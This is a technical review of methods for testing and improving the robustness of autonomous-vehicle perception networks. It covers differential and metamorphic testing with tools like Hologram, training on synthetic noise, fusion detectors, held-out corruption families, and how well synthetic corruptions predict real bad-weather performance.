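Symonds (2019), in *ANSYS and Edge Case Research combine efforts to improve edge case simulations*, reported that Ansys signed an agreement in September 2019 to build Hologram into its software. FenderBender (2019) reported the launch of SCADE Vision six days later. The two companies stayed close, and Matt Zack of Ansys chaired Edge Case's board when Edge Case replaced Wagner as chief executive in 2024, according to Edge Case Research's *Edge Case Appoints Nathan Parker as New Chief Executive Officer*.

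Edge Case now works mainly on safety cases, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough. In 2026 it spent three months auditing the safety case of Aurora, a self-driving truck company, and endorsed it. Truck News' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora's autonomous trucking safety case* notes that Aurora's chief executive sits on Edge Case's board, although Aurora says he had no part in the audit. In September 2026 Edge Case launched Guardian, which links hazard analyses, design documents and test results so that engineers can see how a change affects risk (Help Net Security's *Edge Case launches Guardian, an AI platform for tracking risk across autonomous* (2026)). Guardian organises the kind of evidence that Hologram produced, but it does not itself run a perception network on altered frames.

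The status of SCADE Vision is less clear. Ansys promoted the 2025 R2 release of its embedded software with improvements to SCADE and Scade One, two tools for writing control and display software that must meet certification standards. At least one other company still sells software that gets many tests from one recording. BetaKit's *Qvyon Technologies emerges from stealth with $8 million USD* describes a Montréal start-up whose software generates many variations of a customer's recording to show where a vehicle or robot makes mistakes.

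### Objects that the network misses both times

Comparing two runs measures whether the network's outputs are consistent, but consistent outputs can still be wrong. The table lists the possible outcomes for a real pedestrian and for a shadow that looks like one.

| On the road | Original frame | Altered frame | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | detected | lost | correct flag |
| Pedestrian | missed | missed | no flag |
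| Pedestrian | missed | detected | correct flag, if the program also looks for new detections |
| Shadow | reported as a pedestrian | not reported | false flag |
| Shadow | reported as a pedestrian | reported as a pedestrian | no flag |

The second row contains the most dangerous failures. Ansys gives the example of a network that reliably found pedestrians on a city street but missed a construction worker in a neon yellow vest, because its training data contained no such vests. A network like that might give the worker a score of 0.03 in the original frame and 0.02 in the blurred one. It detects no one in either frame, so the comparison flags nothing. The comparison could still catch the problem if the network found the worker in a few frames, for example at a certain distance, but not if it missed the worker in every frame. The method is good at finding objects whose scores lie near the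 confidence threshold.

A shortcut in SCADE Vision may widen this gap. According to Ansys, the program does the second run when the first has detected objects of interest. This saves computing time on empty roads. But if the network misses a lone pedestrian on an otherwise empty road, the program skips the run on the sharpened copy, which might have revealed the person.

The case in the fourth row wastes the reviewer's time. When blur removes a false alarm, the output has improved, but the program reports a miss because a detection has vanished. How often this happens depends on how many false alarms the network produces and how unstable they are. Raising the confidence threshold for the first run removes many false alarms, but also drops some real objects from the comparison.

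A flag can also be correct by the table's definition and still be of little use. Blur can erase the few pixels that show a distant person, and missing someone who is no longer visible shouldn't count against the network. Ansys limits the alterations to what a human viewer can still recognise, but applying that limit to the whole picture doesn't guarantee that each small object in it stays recognisable.

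### When the flags are worth checking

Whether the method is worth using depends on how many of its flags mark real faults and how rare faults are in the footage as a whole. In an invented example, a company cuts 1,000 hours of recordings into 360,000 ten-second clips. The network misses or nearly misses a real object in 1,800 of them (0.5%). A reviewer needs one minute to check a clip.

| Share of clips flagged | Share of flags that are real | Review time | Faults found | Review time per fault |
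|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flags, all clips reviewed | – | 6,000 hours | 1,800 | 200 minutes |
| 1% | 25% | 60 hours | 900 | 4 minutes |
| 1% | 2% | 60 hours | 72 | 50 minutes |
| 10% | 4% | 600 hours | 1,440 | 25 minutes |

In the second row, the reviewer finds a fault every four minutes instead of every 200, which is 50 times as fast. In general, the speed-up is

speed-up = p / b

where p is the share of flags that are real and b is the share of all clips that contain a fault. A 30-fold speed-up could mean that 90% of flags are real and 3% of clips contain faults. It could also mean that 15% of flags are real and 0.5% of clips contain faults. In the second case, the reviewer would throw away 17 flags out of every 20. Ansys's claim fits both, so it doesn't tell a buyer how much of the reviewers' time would go on false flags.

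Computing adds to the cost of review. Suppose that a graphics processor costs $2 an hour and processes an hour of footage in an hour, and that a reviewer costs $20 an hour. The second run over all the footage then costs $2,000, and reviewing the 3,600 flagged clips costs $1,200. Finding a fault by reviewing clips at random costs about $67, so the method is worth its total cost of $3,200 if at least 48 of the flagged clips, or only 1.3%, lead to faults.

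The speed-up doesn't account for faults that the program doesn't flag. In the second row, the program leaves 900 of the 1,800 faults unflagged. These aren't a random half, because they include every object that the network missed consistently. The flagged clips may be enough for debugging, but a team that wants to estimate how often the network fails also has to label a random sample of the unflagged clips.

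Faults also take longer to find as networks improve, if the number of false flags stays the same. If the number of faults in the footage falls from 1,800 to 180 and the program still catches half of them but raises the same 2,700 false flags, only about 3% of flags are real and each fault takes 31 minutes to find. An experiment from the University of Michigan suggests that the number of false flags does not stay the same.

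### Comparing neighbouring frames and paired cameras

*Failing to Learn* (Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) looks for missed detections in unlabelled video without altering any frames. A moving camera produces many slightly different pictures of the same car. If the network finds the car in one picture but not in the next, it has probably missed the car in the second. Ford funded the work.

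The researchers looked for missed detections in two kinds of image pairs, video frames and stereo images. In video, a tracker follows each detected car from frame to frame by its appearance. If the tracker still places a car in the current frame but no detection overlaps it with an IoU of at least 0.5, the system records a possible miss. In stereo pairs, the system moves each detection box from one camera's image into the other's, using the median horizontal shift of the pixels inside the box. It also records a possible miss if no detection matches the shifted box.

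Many of these candidates are wrong because the tracker drifts, the distance estimate is poor or the original detection was a false alarm. A second program therefore separates the correct candidates from the wrong ones. It is a random forest, a set of decision trees whose predictions are combined by vote. Its inputs are simple facts such as the candidate's size, position and overlap with nearby boxes, and do not include the pixels. The researchers trained it on 12 sequences from a video game, which provides the correct answers automatically, and tested it on 92 other game sequences and on KITTI, a labelled set of real street recordings.

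The table gives results for the SSD, Faster R-CNN and RRC detectors. "All candidates" means that the system flags every possible miss without ranking them, so the average precision should equal the share of candidates that are real misses.

| Detector and source of pairs | Game, all candidates | Game, sorted | KITTI, all candidates | KITTI, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, tracking | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
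| Faster R-CNN, tracking | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| RRC, tracking | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| SSD, stereo | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Faster R-CNN, stereo | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| RRC, stereo | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

Before sorting, between 13% and 56% of the candidates were false. RRC, the most accurate of the three detectors, had the smallest share of false candidates, probably because it raised fewer false alarms. This is encouraging for any method that looks for inconsistent detections, including Hologram, because false flags can become less common as detectors make fewer errors.

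The test conditions favoured the system, though, because the detectors were trained only on game images and so made many more mistakes on KITTI than a carmaker's network should. When real misses are common, it's easier to keep false alarms to a small share of the suspected misses. The experiments covered only cars, and in the game footage only cars at least 25 pixels tall. The researchers say that extending the system to other objects would be trivial, but they didn't test it on pedestrians, who are narrower and hide each other more easily in a crowd.

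The scores also describe only how clean the list is. A car that the detector never finds in any frame or in either camera doesn't become a candidate, so it can't lower the score. To see how much the system improved detection overall, the researchers added the recovered cars to the detector's output on KITTI and compared F1 scores. The F1 score combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

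For RRC, the score rose from 83.95% to 87.52%. By the formula, mistakes fell from about 38 to 29 per 100 correct detections. For Faster R-CNN, the score rose by less than one percentage point. Most mistakes therefore remained, even though the list of suspected misses was quite accurate.

Tracking and stereo found mostly different misses. On the game footage, the system flagged 13,205 RRC errors through tracking and 8,572 through stereo, but only 2,637 through both. Comparing each frame with a blurred copy would probably find others, because a stationary car in steady light may look nearly the same in every frame and from both cameras.

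When a car drops out of the detections between two original frames, the system failed on the road, whereas a car that disappears only after blurring suggests that the system would fail in worse conditions. An engineer would use the original frames to investigate last week's driving and the blurred ones to prepare for a dirty lens.

The researchers also ran the system on unlabelled recordings from Oxford and plotted the suspected misses on a map. Some junctions had about twice as many per frame as similar-looking ones. Without labels, nobody could confirm the misses, but a company could use such a map to decide where to send its test cars or spend its labelling budget.

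### Editing a scene so that the answer is known

Woodlief and colleagues built their oracle differently. Their program edits the contents of a labelled picture and makes the same edit to the label. If it pastes a car onto the road, it also marks those pixels as "car", so the correct label for the new picture is known. The method needs labelled pictures to start with, but it can make many tests from each one.

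The program works with Cityscapes, whose labels assign every pixel to a class. To add a car, it cuts one out of another picture and pastes it at the same position in the frame, which keeps its size and perspective roughly right. It checks that the car stands on the road, that the two pictures have similar vanishing points and that the car's brightness matches that of the area it will cover. It can also add a pedestrian in a similar way, or change a car's colour.

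The researchers made 150,000 tests, 50,000 of each type, from 3,433 labelled pictures and ran them on five leading networks. They counted an inconsistency when the share of correctly classified pixels fell by at least one percentage point compared with the original picture. The 750,000 runs produced 1,210 inconsistencies, or about one in 620. Added cars caused 877 of them, added people 280 and colour changes 53. The two networks with the best scores on the ordinary benchmark had the most inconsistencies, 477 and 211.

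Some inconsistencies came from pictures that no camera could have taken, such as a car without a shadow or a car pasted over a person walking a dog. The three researchers checked every case with a drop of more than five points and a tenth of those with smaller drops. They counted a case as false if any of them judged the picture unrealistic.

| Network | False, drop of 1–5 points | False, drop of 5–10 points | False, drop over 10 points |
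|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA SemSeg | 11% | 67% | 50% |
| EfficientPS | 43% | 47% | 53% |
| DecoupleSegNet | 38% | 75% | no cases |
| SDCNet | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| HRNetV2+OCR | 28% | 67% | no cases |

For four of the five networks, the false share was higher among drops of 5–10 points than among smaller ones. A reviewer who starts with the biggest drops, as most would, will therefore first see the drops most likely to be false. But each check takes only a few seconds and there are few large drops, so the wasted time is tolerable.

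The score is a more serious weakness for safety testing. A Cityscapes picture has about two million pixels, so one percentage point is roughly 20,000 pixels. A pedestrian 60 pixels wide and 180 tall covers at most 10,800. The network could miss an added pedestrian completely, and the drop in the score would still be too small to count. In the researchers' example of an inconsistency caused by an added person, the person stands in front of a bus, which the network then labels as a train. Counting missed people separately would make the same 150,000 pictures a much better test of pedestrian detection.

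The tests take little computing time. Adding a car or a person to a picture takes about 0.6 seconds, and the networks need between 0.6 and 3.4 seconds to process each picture. Even the slowest network would process all 150,000 pictures in about six days on one machine. Labelling that many new photographs by hand, at 90 minutes each, would take 225,000 hours.

*Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (Wang, 2019) describes a similar program that needs no labels. It pastes an extra object into a picture without covering anything the detector has found, then checks that the detections, apart from any of the new object, stay the same. This is an example of metamorphic testing, in which the tester knows how two outputs should relate but not what either should be. Hologram is another example. Eight detectors, including four commercial services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, produced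 38,345 errors on 292,206 pictures.

That is about one in eight, compared with one in 620 for Woodlief and colleagues. Wang's program counts any change in the other detections as an error, including the loss of a false alarm, whereas Woodlief's test counted a change in the pixel labels only if it affected an area larger than most pedestrians. The difference in rates therefore doesn't show that object detectors are 80 times worse than networks that label pixels. Error counts from tests without labels are comparable only when the networks, the alterations and the definition of an error are the same.

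### How fleets choose what to keep

All these methods require recordings, and fleets increasingly discard most of what their sensors produce. Reis, Henle and colleagues (2026), in *From Big Data to Fast Data*, describe the older practice of storing everything and sorting it later in a data centre. Ordinary driving fills most of the storage, while rare and dangerous situations take up very little. They propose that the vehicle should decide what to record as it drives, and they sort the triggers for recording into several types:

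- Rule-based triggers react to a raw signal that crosses a limit, as when a crash recorder detects a sudden deceleration.
- Semantic triggers react to what is in the scene, for instance a particular kind of object or a match with a written description.
- Error-based triggers react when the system behaves differently from what its developers expect. In shadow mode, for example, new software runs in the background without controlling the car, and the vehicle records moments when its decisions differ from the actual driving.
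- Dataset-specific triggers compare a new frame with the data the company already has, and favour frames that are unusual or that fill a gap.

Hologram and the Michigan system are both error-based triggers, but they differ in how much computing they add. Hologram runs the perception network a second time, which roughly doubles the computing for each frame, so it suits a data centre. For the Michigan system, Ramanagopal and colleagues report that the sorting step takes five milliseconds a frame. Many vehicles already run a tracker, so a car could flag suspected misses while driving and upload only those clips.

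Selecting footage in the car saves storage but limits every later test. An error-based trigger doesn't fire when the network consistently misses a pedestrian and no other onboard system contradicts it. If no other trigger fires, the vehicle deletes the footage, and nobody can run a better network over it later to find the person. Keeping a small random sample of ordinary driving, regardless of the triggers, preserves some of these cases.

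## Training on cheap noise and testing on other noise

Adding altered frames to the training data, with labels copied from the originals, usually improves a perception network's performance on the corruption it trained on. But sensor data from the road will also contain defects missing from the training data.

Experiments have given conflicting results on how well a network handles such defects. The three best-known all predate 2025 and tested image classifiers, which identify the main object in a picture without locating it.

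### Networks that beat humans at one kind of noise

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) compared how well people and networks classified distorted photographs. They sorted part of ImageNet into 16 everyday categories, such as car, dog and bottle, so random guessing is right 6.25% of the time. In most of the experiments, five or six people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then clicked on a category.

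The researchers also trained copies of ResNet-50, a widely used network, each on a single kind of distortion. Each copy beat the human observers by a large margin on the distortion it was trained on. On other distortions, it sometimes did slightly better than a network trained on ordinary colour photographs, and sometimes worse.

Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise adds to each pixel a random number drawn evenly from a fixed range. The two look much alike to a person, but a network trained on either one scored close to chance on the other.

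Training on more kinds of distortion didn't solve the problem. Two more networks each trained on all the distortions but one and did well on the eight they had seen. On the noise left out of their training, they scored between 11% and 14%, while a network trained specifically on that noise scored above 70%.

In this experiment, the researchers turned each picture grey and cut its contrast to 30% before adding uniform noise. The network that hadn't trained on uniform noise had trained on grey pictures and low-contrast pictures separately, but never on pictures with both low contrast and noise. Part of its failure may therefore come from the combination.

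### Gaussian noise that helps with blur and fog

In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) got a much better result from noise. They fine-tuned, or further trained, a ResNet-50 that had already learned ImageNet. In each batch they added Gaussian noise to half of the pictures and left the other half clean. Of the several values they tried for the spread σ, about 0.5 worked best, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

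The table gives the percentage of pictures each network classified correctly in the clean set and in ImageNet-C, the suite of fifteen corruptions. The last column can be calculated from the two before it, because three of the fifteen corruptions are noise. AugMix, another group's training method, blends several simple edits of a picture into one.

| Training | Clean | All 15 corruptions | The 12 without noise | The 3 noise types |
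|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 39.2 | 42.3 | about 27 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9 | 49.4 | 47.1 | about 59 |
| Gaussian noise, five values of σ | 76.1 | 49.2 | 45.2 | about 65 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 48.3 | 50.4 | about 40 |

Fine-tuning on noise with σ = 0.5 raised accuracy on blur, weather and digital corruptions by 4.8 points and lowered accuracy on clean pictures by only 0.2 points. The network had seen no blur or fog during fine-tuning, so the improvement did transfer to new corruptions. But accuracy on the noise types rose by about 32 points, almost seven times as much.

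The third row uses the same five values of σ as ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise. Training on them gave the best result on the noise types but a worse one on everything else. This difference does not show up in the average over all fifteen corruptions, where the two noise-trained networks are only 0.2 points apart.

Rusak and colleagues put such scores in brackets to warn readers that the training and test corruptions overlapped. They also trained a network on speckle noise, which is stronger in brighter pixels and isn't one of the fifteen test corruptions. That network scored 46.4% on the full suite. Using speckle noise follows the rule against training on the test corruptions, but it closely resembles the three noise types in the test.

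### Measuring how alike two corruptions are

In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) showed that a resemblance between training edits and test noise can go unnoticed. They trained networks on small pictures with various edits, not including motion blur, then tested the networks on motion-blurred pictures. Colour edits didn't help, but geometric edits helped a lot because the training method overlaid shifted copies of a picture, which looks like blur.

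Counting changed pixels is a poor way to measure resemblance. Michaelis and colleagues found that impulse noise, which alters only a few pixels, does drastic damage to a detector, while fog alters the whole picture but leaves its local structure intact. Mintun and colleagues therefore compared corruptions by their effect inside a network. Just before a classifier names an object, it has reduced the picture to a list of numbers, called features. If h(x) is the list for picture x, the effect of an edit t is the average shift it causes:

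f(t) = average over pictures x of [h(t(x)) − h(x)]

The distance between a training recipe and a test corruption c is then the gap between c and the closest edit a that the recipe produces:

distance = minimum over a of ‖f(a) − average f(c)‖

The formula uses the closest edit rather than the average one because a network needs only a few similar examples. In one test, the researchers trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur and gradually reduced the share of impulse noise. The error on impulse noise stayed low until that share was almost zero.

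They then trained networks with 512 recipes, one for every combination of nine simple edits. The rank correlation between distance and error, where 1 means identical rankings of the recipes, was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 standard corruptions, but not for brightness.

The researchers tested how much of the reported progress depends on the training noise resembling the test noise. They wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like the standard fifteen. They matched the difficulty of the two sets, so a network with ordinary training has an error rate of 57.7% on the new set and 58.1% on the old one. The table shows by how many percentage points several training methods reduced the error on each set.

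| Training method | Reduction on standard corruptions | Reduction on dissimilar corruptions | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13% |
| Restyled pictures added | 5.7 | 1.9 | 33% |
| Learned worst-case noise | 9.3 | 3.8 | 41% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55% |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60% |
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65% |

All the methods lost part of their benefit. Rusak and colleagues trained a second network to produce worst-case noise, the noise that most confuses the classifier. Training on this noise kept less than half of its benefit, and methods that mix many kinds of edit mostly kept more. The comparison is less exact for worst-case noise and DeepAugment, because other groups had already trained those networks with different settings.

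The new set isn't simply harder. Five other robust networks, which don't rely mainly on altered training pictures, showed no consistent loss on it.

The distance measure can also be wrong. One of the ten new corruptions scatters dark pixels over the picture, much as impulse noise scatters bright ones, yet the two are far apart by this measure. All the methods did well on this corruption. Without it and a checkerboard pattern, Patch Gaussian has an error of 57.2%, compared with 57.4% for ordinary training, so its benefit almost disappears.

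### How far the three experiments agree

Rusak and colleagues point out that Geirhos and colleagues used much stronger distortions. For instance, the salt-and-pepper noise replaced up to 95% of the pixels. Cutting the contrast to 30% before adding uniform noise also makes the noise more than three times as strong relative to the scene. A network trained on such pictures may learn methods that work only for that noise.

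Severity is probably not the whole explanation, since noise with a σ of 0.5 is stronger than the highest of the five levels in ImageNet-C (0.38). Another difference is that Geirhos's networks learned from scratch on distorted pictures, whereas Rusak's had already learned to recognise objects in clean ones. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell from these results how much each difference matters.

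The groups also used different baselines. Geirhos compared a network on unfamiliar noise with one trained on that noise and found it far behind, while Rusak compared a noise-trained network with an ordinary one and found it somewhat ahead. Both results can hold for the same network. If noise training raises a classifier's accuracy on blur and fog from 42% to 47%, training on blur and fog might still have raised it far more.

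Mintun's results fit this reading because training helped on similar corruptions and helped less as the corruptions became less similar. The failure of training to carry over between salt-and-pepper and uniform noise is harder to explain, because the two look alike to people. They may still be far apart in a network's features, which Mintun's measure could be used to check. Until someone checks this, an engineer who trains on one noise model should expect a large improvement on that noise and a smaller one on some other corruptions, but shouldn't count on improvement on any particular new corruption.

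### Restyled photographs for street scenes

Detectors have a harder task than classifiers because they must also find small objects and place boxes around them. Michaelis and colleagues measured a detector's average score over the fifteen corruptions as a percentage of its score on clean images. Faster R-CNN, a standard detector of the time, scored 60% on the fairly simple photographs of PASCAL VOC, 50% on COCO and only 33% on Cityscapes, whose street scenes contain many small objects.

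The researchers then tried a training method that uses none of the fifteen corruptions. A neural network redraws each training photograph with the textures of a randomly chosen painting. The cars and people stay in place, so the labels remain valid, but the detector can no longer rely on texture to recognise objects. The table gives the average precision (AP), on a scale from 0 to 100, of Faster R-CNN on Cityscapes, including the version with synthetic fog.

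| Training pictures | Clean | 15 corruptions | Thin fog (β = 0.005) | Thick fog (β = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.4 | 12.2 | 30.2 | 18.7 |
| Restyled | 28.5 | 14.7 | 26.2 | 22.5 |
| Both | 36.3 | 17.2 | 32.2 | 26.2 |

Training on both sets raised the corrupted score by 41% with almost no loss on clean pictures. On COCO, it raised the corrupted score by 2.2 points but lowered the clean score by 1.7. Training on restyled pictures alone was a poor tradeoff because it lowered the clean score by about eight points on Cityscapes and almost 15 on COCO.

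The improvement in thick fog is good evidence of transfer, since the training pictures contained no artificial fog. But the detector still lost more than half of its clean score on the fifteen corruptions. In Mintun's table, restyling kept only a third of its benefit for classifiers on dissimilar corruptions, so a detector's gain on the standard suite may also overstate how well it would do on other corruptions.

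### Retraining a detector on its own failures

A company could also search for corruptions that make its detector fail and train on those. Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner tried this with YOLOv3 in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*. They trained the detector on 10,000 pictures of crowds and set aside another 5,000 for the search. The search program altered the 5,000 pictures and recorded a failure when the detector's score on the altered copy fell to 60% or less of its score on the original (30% or less in a stricter version). The researchers added the altered pictures that caused failures to the 10,000 training pictures and retrained the detector with the same settings.

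On average, the retrained detectors scored 26% higher on clean pictures (from 43 to about 55 mAP) and 37% higher on the fifteen standard corruptions (from 25 to about 35 mAP). The share of their clean score that they kept under corruption rose only from 58% to about 63%, so most of the improvement under corruption came from the detectors being better overall.

The cause of the improvement is uncertain because the added failures included reserve pictures that the original detector had never seen, and the researchers did not train a comparison detector on an equal number of randomly chosen reserve pictures. They did retrain other detectors on adversarial pictures, whose pixels were changed to make the detector output many false boxes. Those detectors improved by 27% on clean pictures and 36% on the standard corruptions, almost exactly as much as the detector retrained on failures from the search,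 so the kind of failure that the search found seems to have mattered little. Blur and contrast changes occurred in both the search and the final test, but this overlap can't explain why the adversarial pictures worked nearly as well.

Software testers had hoped to use neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that a picture activates, as a guide to untested behaviour. In the experiment, the average gain under corruption was 36.7% when the program kept only failures that also raised coverage, and 39.3% without that condition.

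### Camera, lidar and fusion detectors in 2025 and 2026

Altering the training data is still the main way to make image networks robust, according to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026). Many recent driving detectors combine camera images with lidar scans, which is called fusion, and researchers test them on corrupted versions of the nuScenes and KITTI driving datasets.

Recent detectors lose less accuracy on corrupted data than those from 2019. *DepthFusion* (2025) reports an mAP of 63.1 on nuScenes-C for the light version of its detector, 6.7 points below its clean score. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports 68.5, against 74.9 on clean data, though snow remained a weak point. During training, its developers withheld a sensor's data with a probability of 15%, so that the detector learned to work with incomplete input.

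Both detectors keep about 90% of their clean score, while Faster R-CNN kept 33% on Cityscapes. But the comparison favours the new detectors, because a fusion detector can rely on its lidar when only the camera image is bad. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) criticises earlier tests for corrupting only one sensor at a time, and adds snow, fog and motion blur to both sensors at the same severity. Its developers trained the network only on clean data, so its test results can't come from familiarity with the test corruptions.

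In *Repair Before You Fuse*, Thai, Ly and colleagues (2026) left the detector unchanged and trained only small correction modules on corrupted data. They placed these modules between the parts that process each sensor's data and the part that combines them. The training corruptions had severities 1 to 3, and the test used 20 types of corruption at all five severities. The table shows the AP for cars on KITTI with one of their detectors, Focals Conv-F.

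| Test data | Original detector | Camera modules only | Lidar modules only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85.9 | 85.8 | 86.2 | 86.0 |
| Snow | 34.6 | 54.7 | 38.8 | 54.7 |
| Fog | 45.1 | 61.3 | 47.2 | 60.3 |
| Gaussian noise in the lidar | 81.5 | 79.9 | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| Gaussian noise in the camera | 81.4 | 80.8 | 79.9 | 81.7 |

The score in snow rose by 20 points, and the score on clean data didn't fall. But the camera modules made the detector slightly worse when the lidar was noisy, and the lidar modules made it slightly worse when the camera was noisy. Only joint training improved results under both kinds of noise. These differences are only one or two points and come from a single training run, so they suggest a problem but don't establish it. On nuScenes data with simulated sensor failures, the modules raised another detector's robustness ratio, which measures how well its mAP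 holds up, from 80.1 to 81.4.

For lidar alone, Han, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving*, paired every clean training scan with a corrupted version. The six kinds of corruption were missing points, extra points, Gaussian noise, background clutter, rain and snow, all at severity 4. They then sorted the scans so that the detector trained first on those that corruption affected least.

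Like Hologram, the sorting step compares detections before and after corruption. Seven existing detectors process both versions of a scan, and a program merges their outputs and computes

u = (mean change in confidence) + (1 − mean IoU) + 0.5 × (share of detections without a partner)

Suppose the detectors find four cars in the clean scan and three of them in the corrupted one. If the confidence in those three changes by 0.1 on average and their boxes overlap with an IoU of 0.8, then u = 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.125 = 0.425. Oddly, a scan that loses every detection can count as less affected than one that loses none. If corruption removes every detection, the first two terms are zero by definition and u is 0.5. If every car is still detected, but with confidence changes of 0.3 and an IoU of 0.6, u is 0.7.

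The method raised AP under corruption by an average of four points across two detectors, two datasets and three object classes. Han and colleagues also made the networks narrower, which reduced processing time by 14% and memory use by 38%. This gain in AP therefore combines the effects of the corrupted scans, their order and the narrower networks. How well it predicts performance on unfamiliar corruptions depends on how much the test corruptions differed from the six used in training.

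### When the same noise model makes the training and test data

If one noise model produces both the training and the test data, the score measures how well the network fits that noise model. In Rusak's figures, training with Gaussian noise raised accuracy from about 27% to 59% on noise of the same kind, but only from 42% to 47% on blur, weather and digital corruptions. A team that reported only the first result would be correct, but a buyer couldn't tell from it how the network handles corruptions it didn't train on.

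Using the same noise model for training and testing also hides errors in that noise model. For example, a filter with a fixed spread can add too little noise to the bright parts of an image. A network trained on images from this filter doesn't learn to handle realistic noise in a bright sky, but it still passes a test made with the same filter because the test images lack that noise too.

Haze filters have the same problem. A network could learn to undo the even loss of contrast from a uniform filter and do well on every picture made with it, yet still miss a distant pedestrian in real haze. A depth-aware filter in the validation set could reveal the fault.

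The validation noise should therefore differ from the training noise in two ways. For a condition that the network has trained on, such as haze, the validation data should come from a different noise model, preferably a more realistic one. This checks whether the network has learned to handle haze in general or only the version it trained on. The validation data should also include kinds of corruption that are absent from training, to check how the network handles unfamiliar ones.

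### Holding out whole families of corruption

Machine-learning teams already keep test pictures out of the training data. Mintun and colleagues argue that they should treat corruptions in the same way and keep some for the final test, because a suite with only fifteen types is a tiny dataset. A camera team might divide its corruptions like this:

| Purpose | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Training | Fixed Gaussian noise, uniform haze, JPEG compression |
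| Choosing between versions | Defocus blur |
| Final validation, trained conditions | Low light based on electron counts, depth-aware haze |
| Final validation, new family | Mud covering part of the lens |

Names are a poor guide to which corruptions belong together. The standard suite classes frosted-glass blur as a blur, but it shuffles neighbouring pixels, so it acts more like noise in Mintun's experiments. Rusak and colleagues note that reducing the number of brightness levels, a common training edit, looks similar to JPEG compression. Mintun and colleagues also say that the suite's four extra development corruptions are too similar to the main fifteen for this purpose.

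The team also has to check its whole training program for edits that resemble the held-out family, because many programs apply colour changes, shifts or light blur by default. As the mixture of impulse noise and motion blur showed, a network can learn a corruption from even a small share of similar pictures, so a default edit that affects one picture in a hundred could spoil the test.

With four families of noise, a team can train four networks, leaving a different family out of each one's training, and average their scores on the families left out. This average measures the training method rather than the network that goes into the car. If the team trains that network on all four families, they will need a fifth family to test it on.

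Holding out a corruption the car will certainly meet, such as fog, makes the car worse in fog. For common conditions like this, it is better to train on the corruption and validate with a different model of it. The held-out families should stand in for unexpected conditions. A team can add them to the training data of a later version if it replaces them in the test.

The number of families limits what such a test can prove. Suppose, generously, that the held-out families are a random sample of all the kinds of corruption a car might meet. If the network passes on all n of them, the share of kinds on which it fails could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

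q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For three families q is 63%, and for ten it is 26%. Bringing q below 5% would take 59 truly different families, nearly four times the number of corruptions in the standard suite. Testing more pictures from the same three families doesn't lower q, because it gives a more exact score for those families but no information about others.

Real teams don't draw their families at random either. They choose corruptions that someone has thought of and can write as a filter, and they learn from each result. Once engineers have changed the network because it failed on mud, mud is part of development, and the next version needs a new test. The filters may also share faults, such as adding sensor noise after the camera has already processed the picture. Splitting the filters between training and testing can't reveal these shared faults, so a team has to compare the filters with recordings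 from real bad weather.

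## Whether synthetic corruptions predict performance in real bad weather

A test with synthetic fog may correctly predict how networks rank in real fog, what score each one will get, or which objects each one will miss. Most published comparisons check only the ranking, because that requires just two average scores per network.

### Scoring every pixel of a street scene

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared networks for semantic segmentation. Such a network doesn't draw boxes. It assigns every pixel to a class, such as road, car or person. The usual score, mean intersection over union (mIoU), applies the overlap measure for boxes to pixels. For each class,

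IoU = hits / (hits + false alarms + misses)

with all three counted in pixels, and the mIoU is the average over the classes. Suppose 1,000 pixels show people and the network labels 900 pixels as "person", 700 of them correctly. The IoU for people is then 700 / (700 + 200 + 300), or 58%.

Because mIoU averages over classes, the road does not dominate the score even though it fills much of every picture. But a network can still miss a distant pedestrian with almost no change in mIoU, as is also true of the pixel score used by Woodlief and colleagues.

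The researchers list 26 network designs, from U-Net (2015) to InternImage (2023), some in two versions. All were trained only on the Cityscapes training pictures, which show streets in ordinary weather. For the synthetic test, the researchers applied the standard fifteen corruptions to the 500 Cityscapes validation pictures. They used only severity 3 because they considered severity 1 too weak and severity 5 too strong. For the real test, they used ACDC, a labelled set of street pictures taken in fog, rain or snow, or at night.

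### How often the synthetic test picks the better network

The researchers measured agreement with Pearson's correlation r. It is 1 if the real scores rise in a straight line with the synthetic ones, and 0 if there is no such trend. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, r also gives the chance that the synthetic test puts two randomly chosen networks in the right order:

share in the right order = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

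The last column of the table uses this formula. Tossing a coin would get 50%.

| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all fifteen | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 77% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 83% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 74% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 61% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 59% |

Agnihotri and colleagues call the first correlation strong and conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing networks. That conclusion is reasonable for a team dropping the weakest of twenty candidates, but less so for a team choosing between two good ones, because the average score ranks the wrong network higher in almost a quarter of random pairs, and more often when the two are close.

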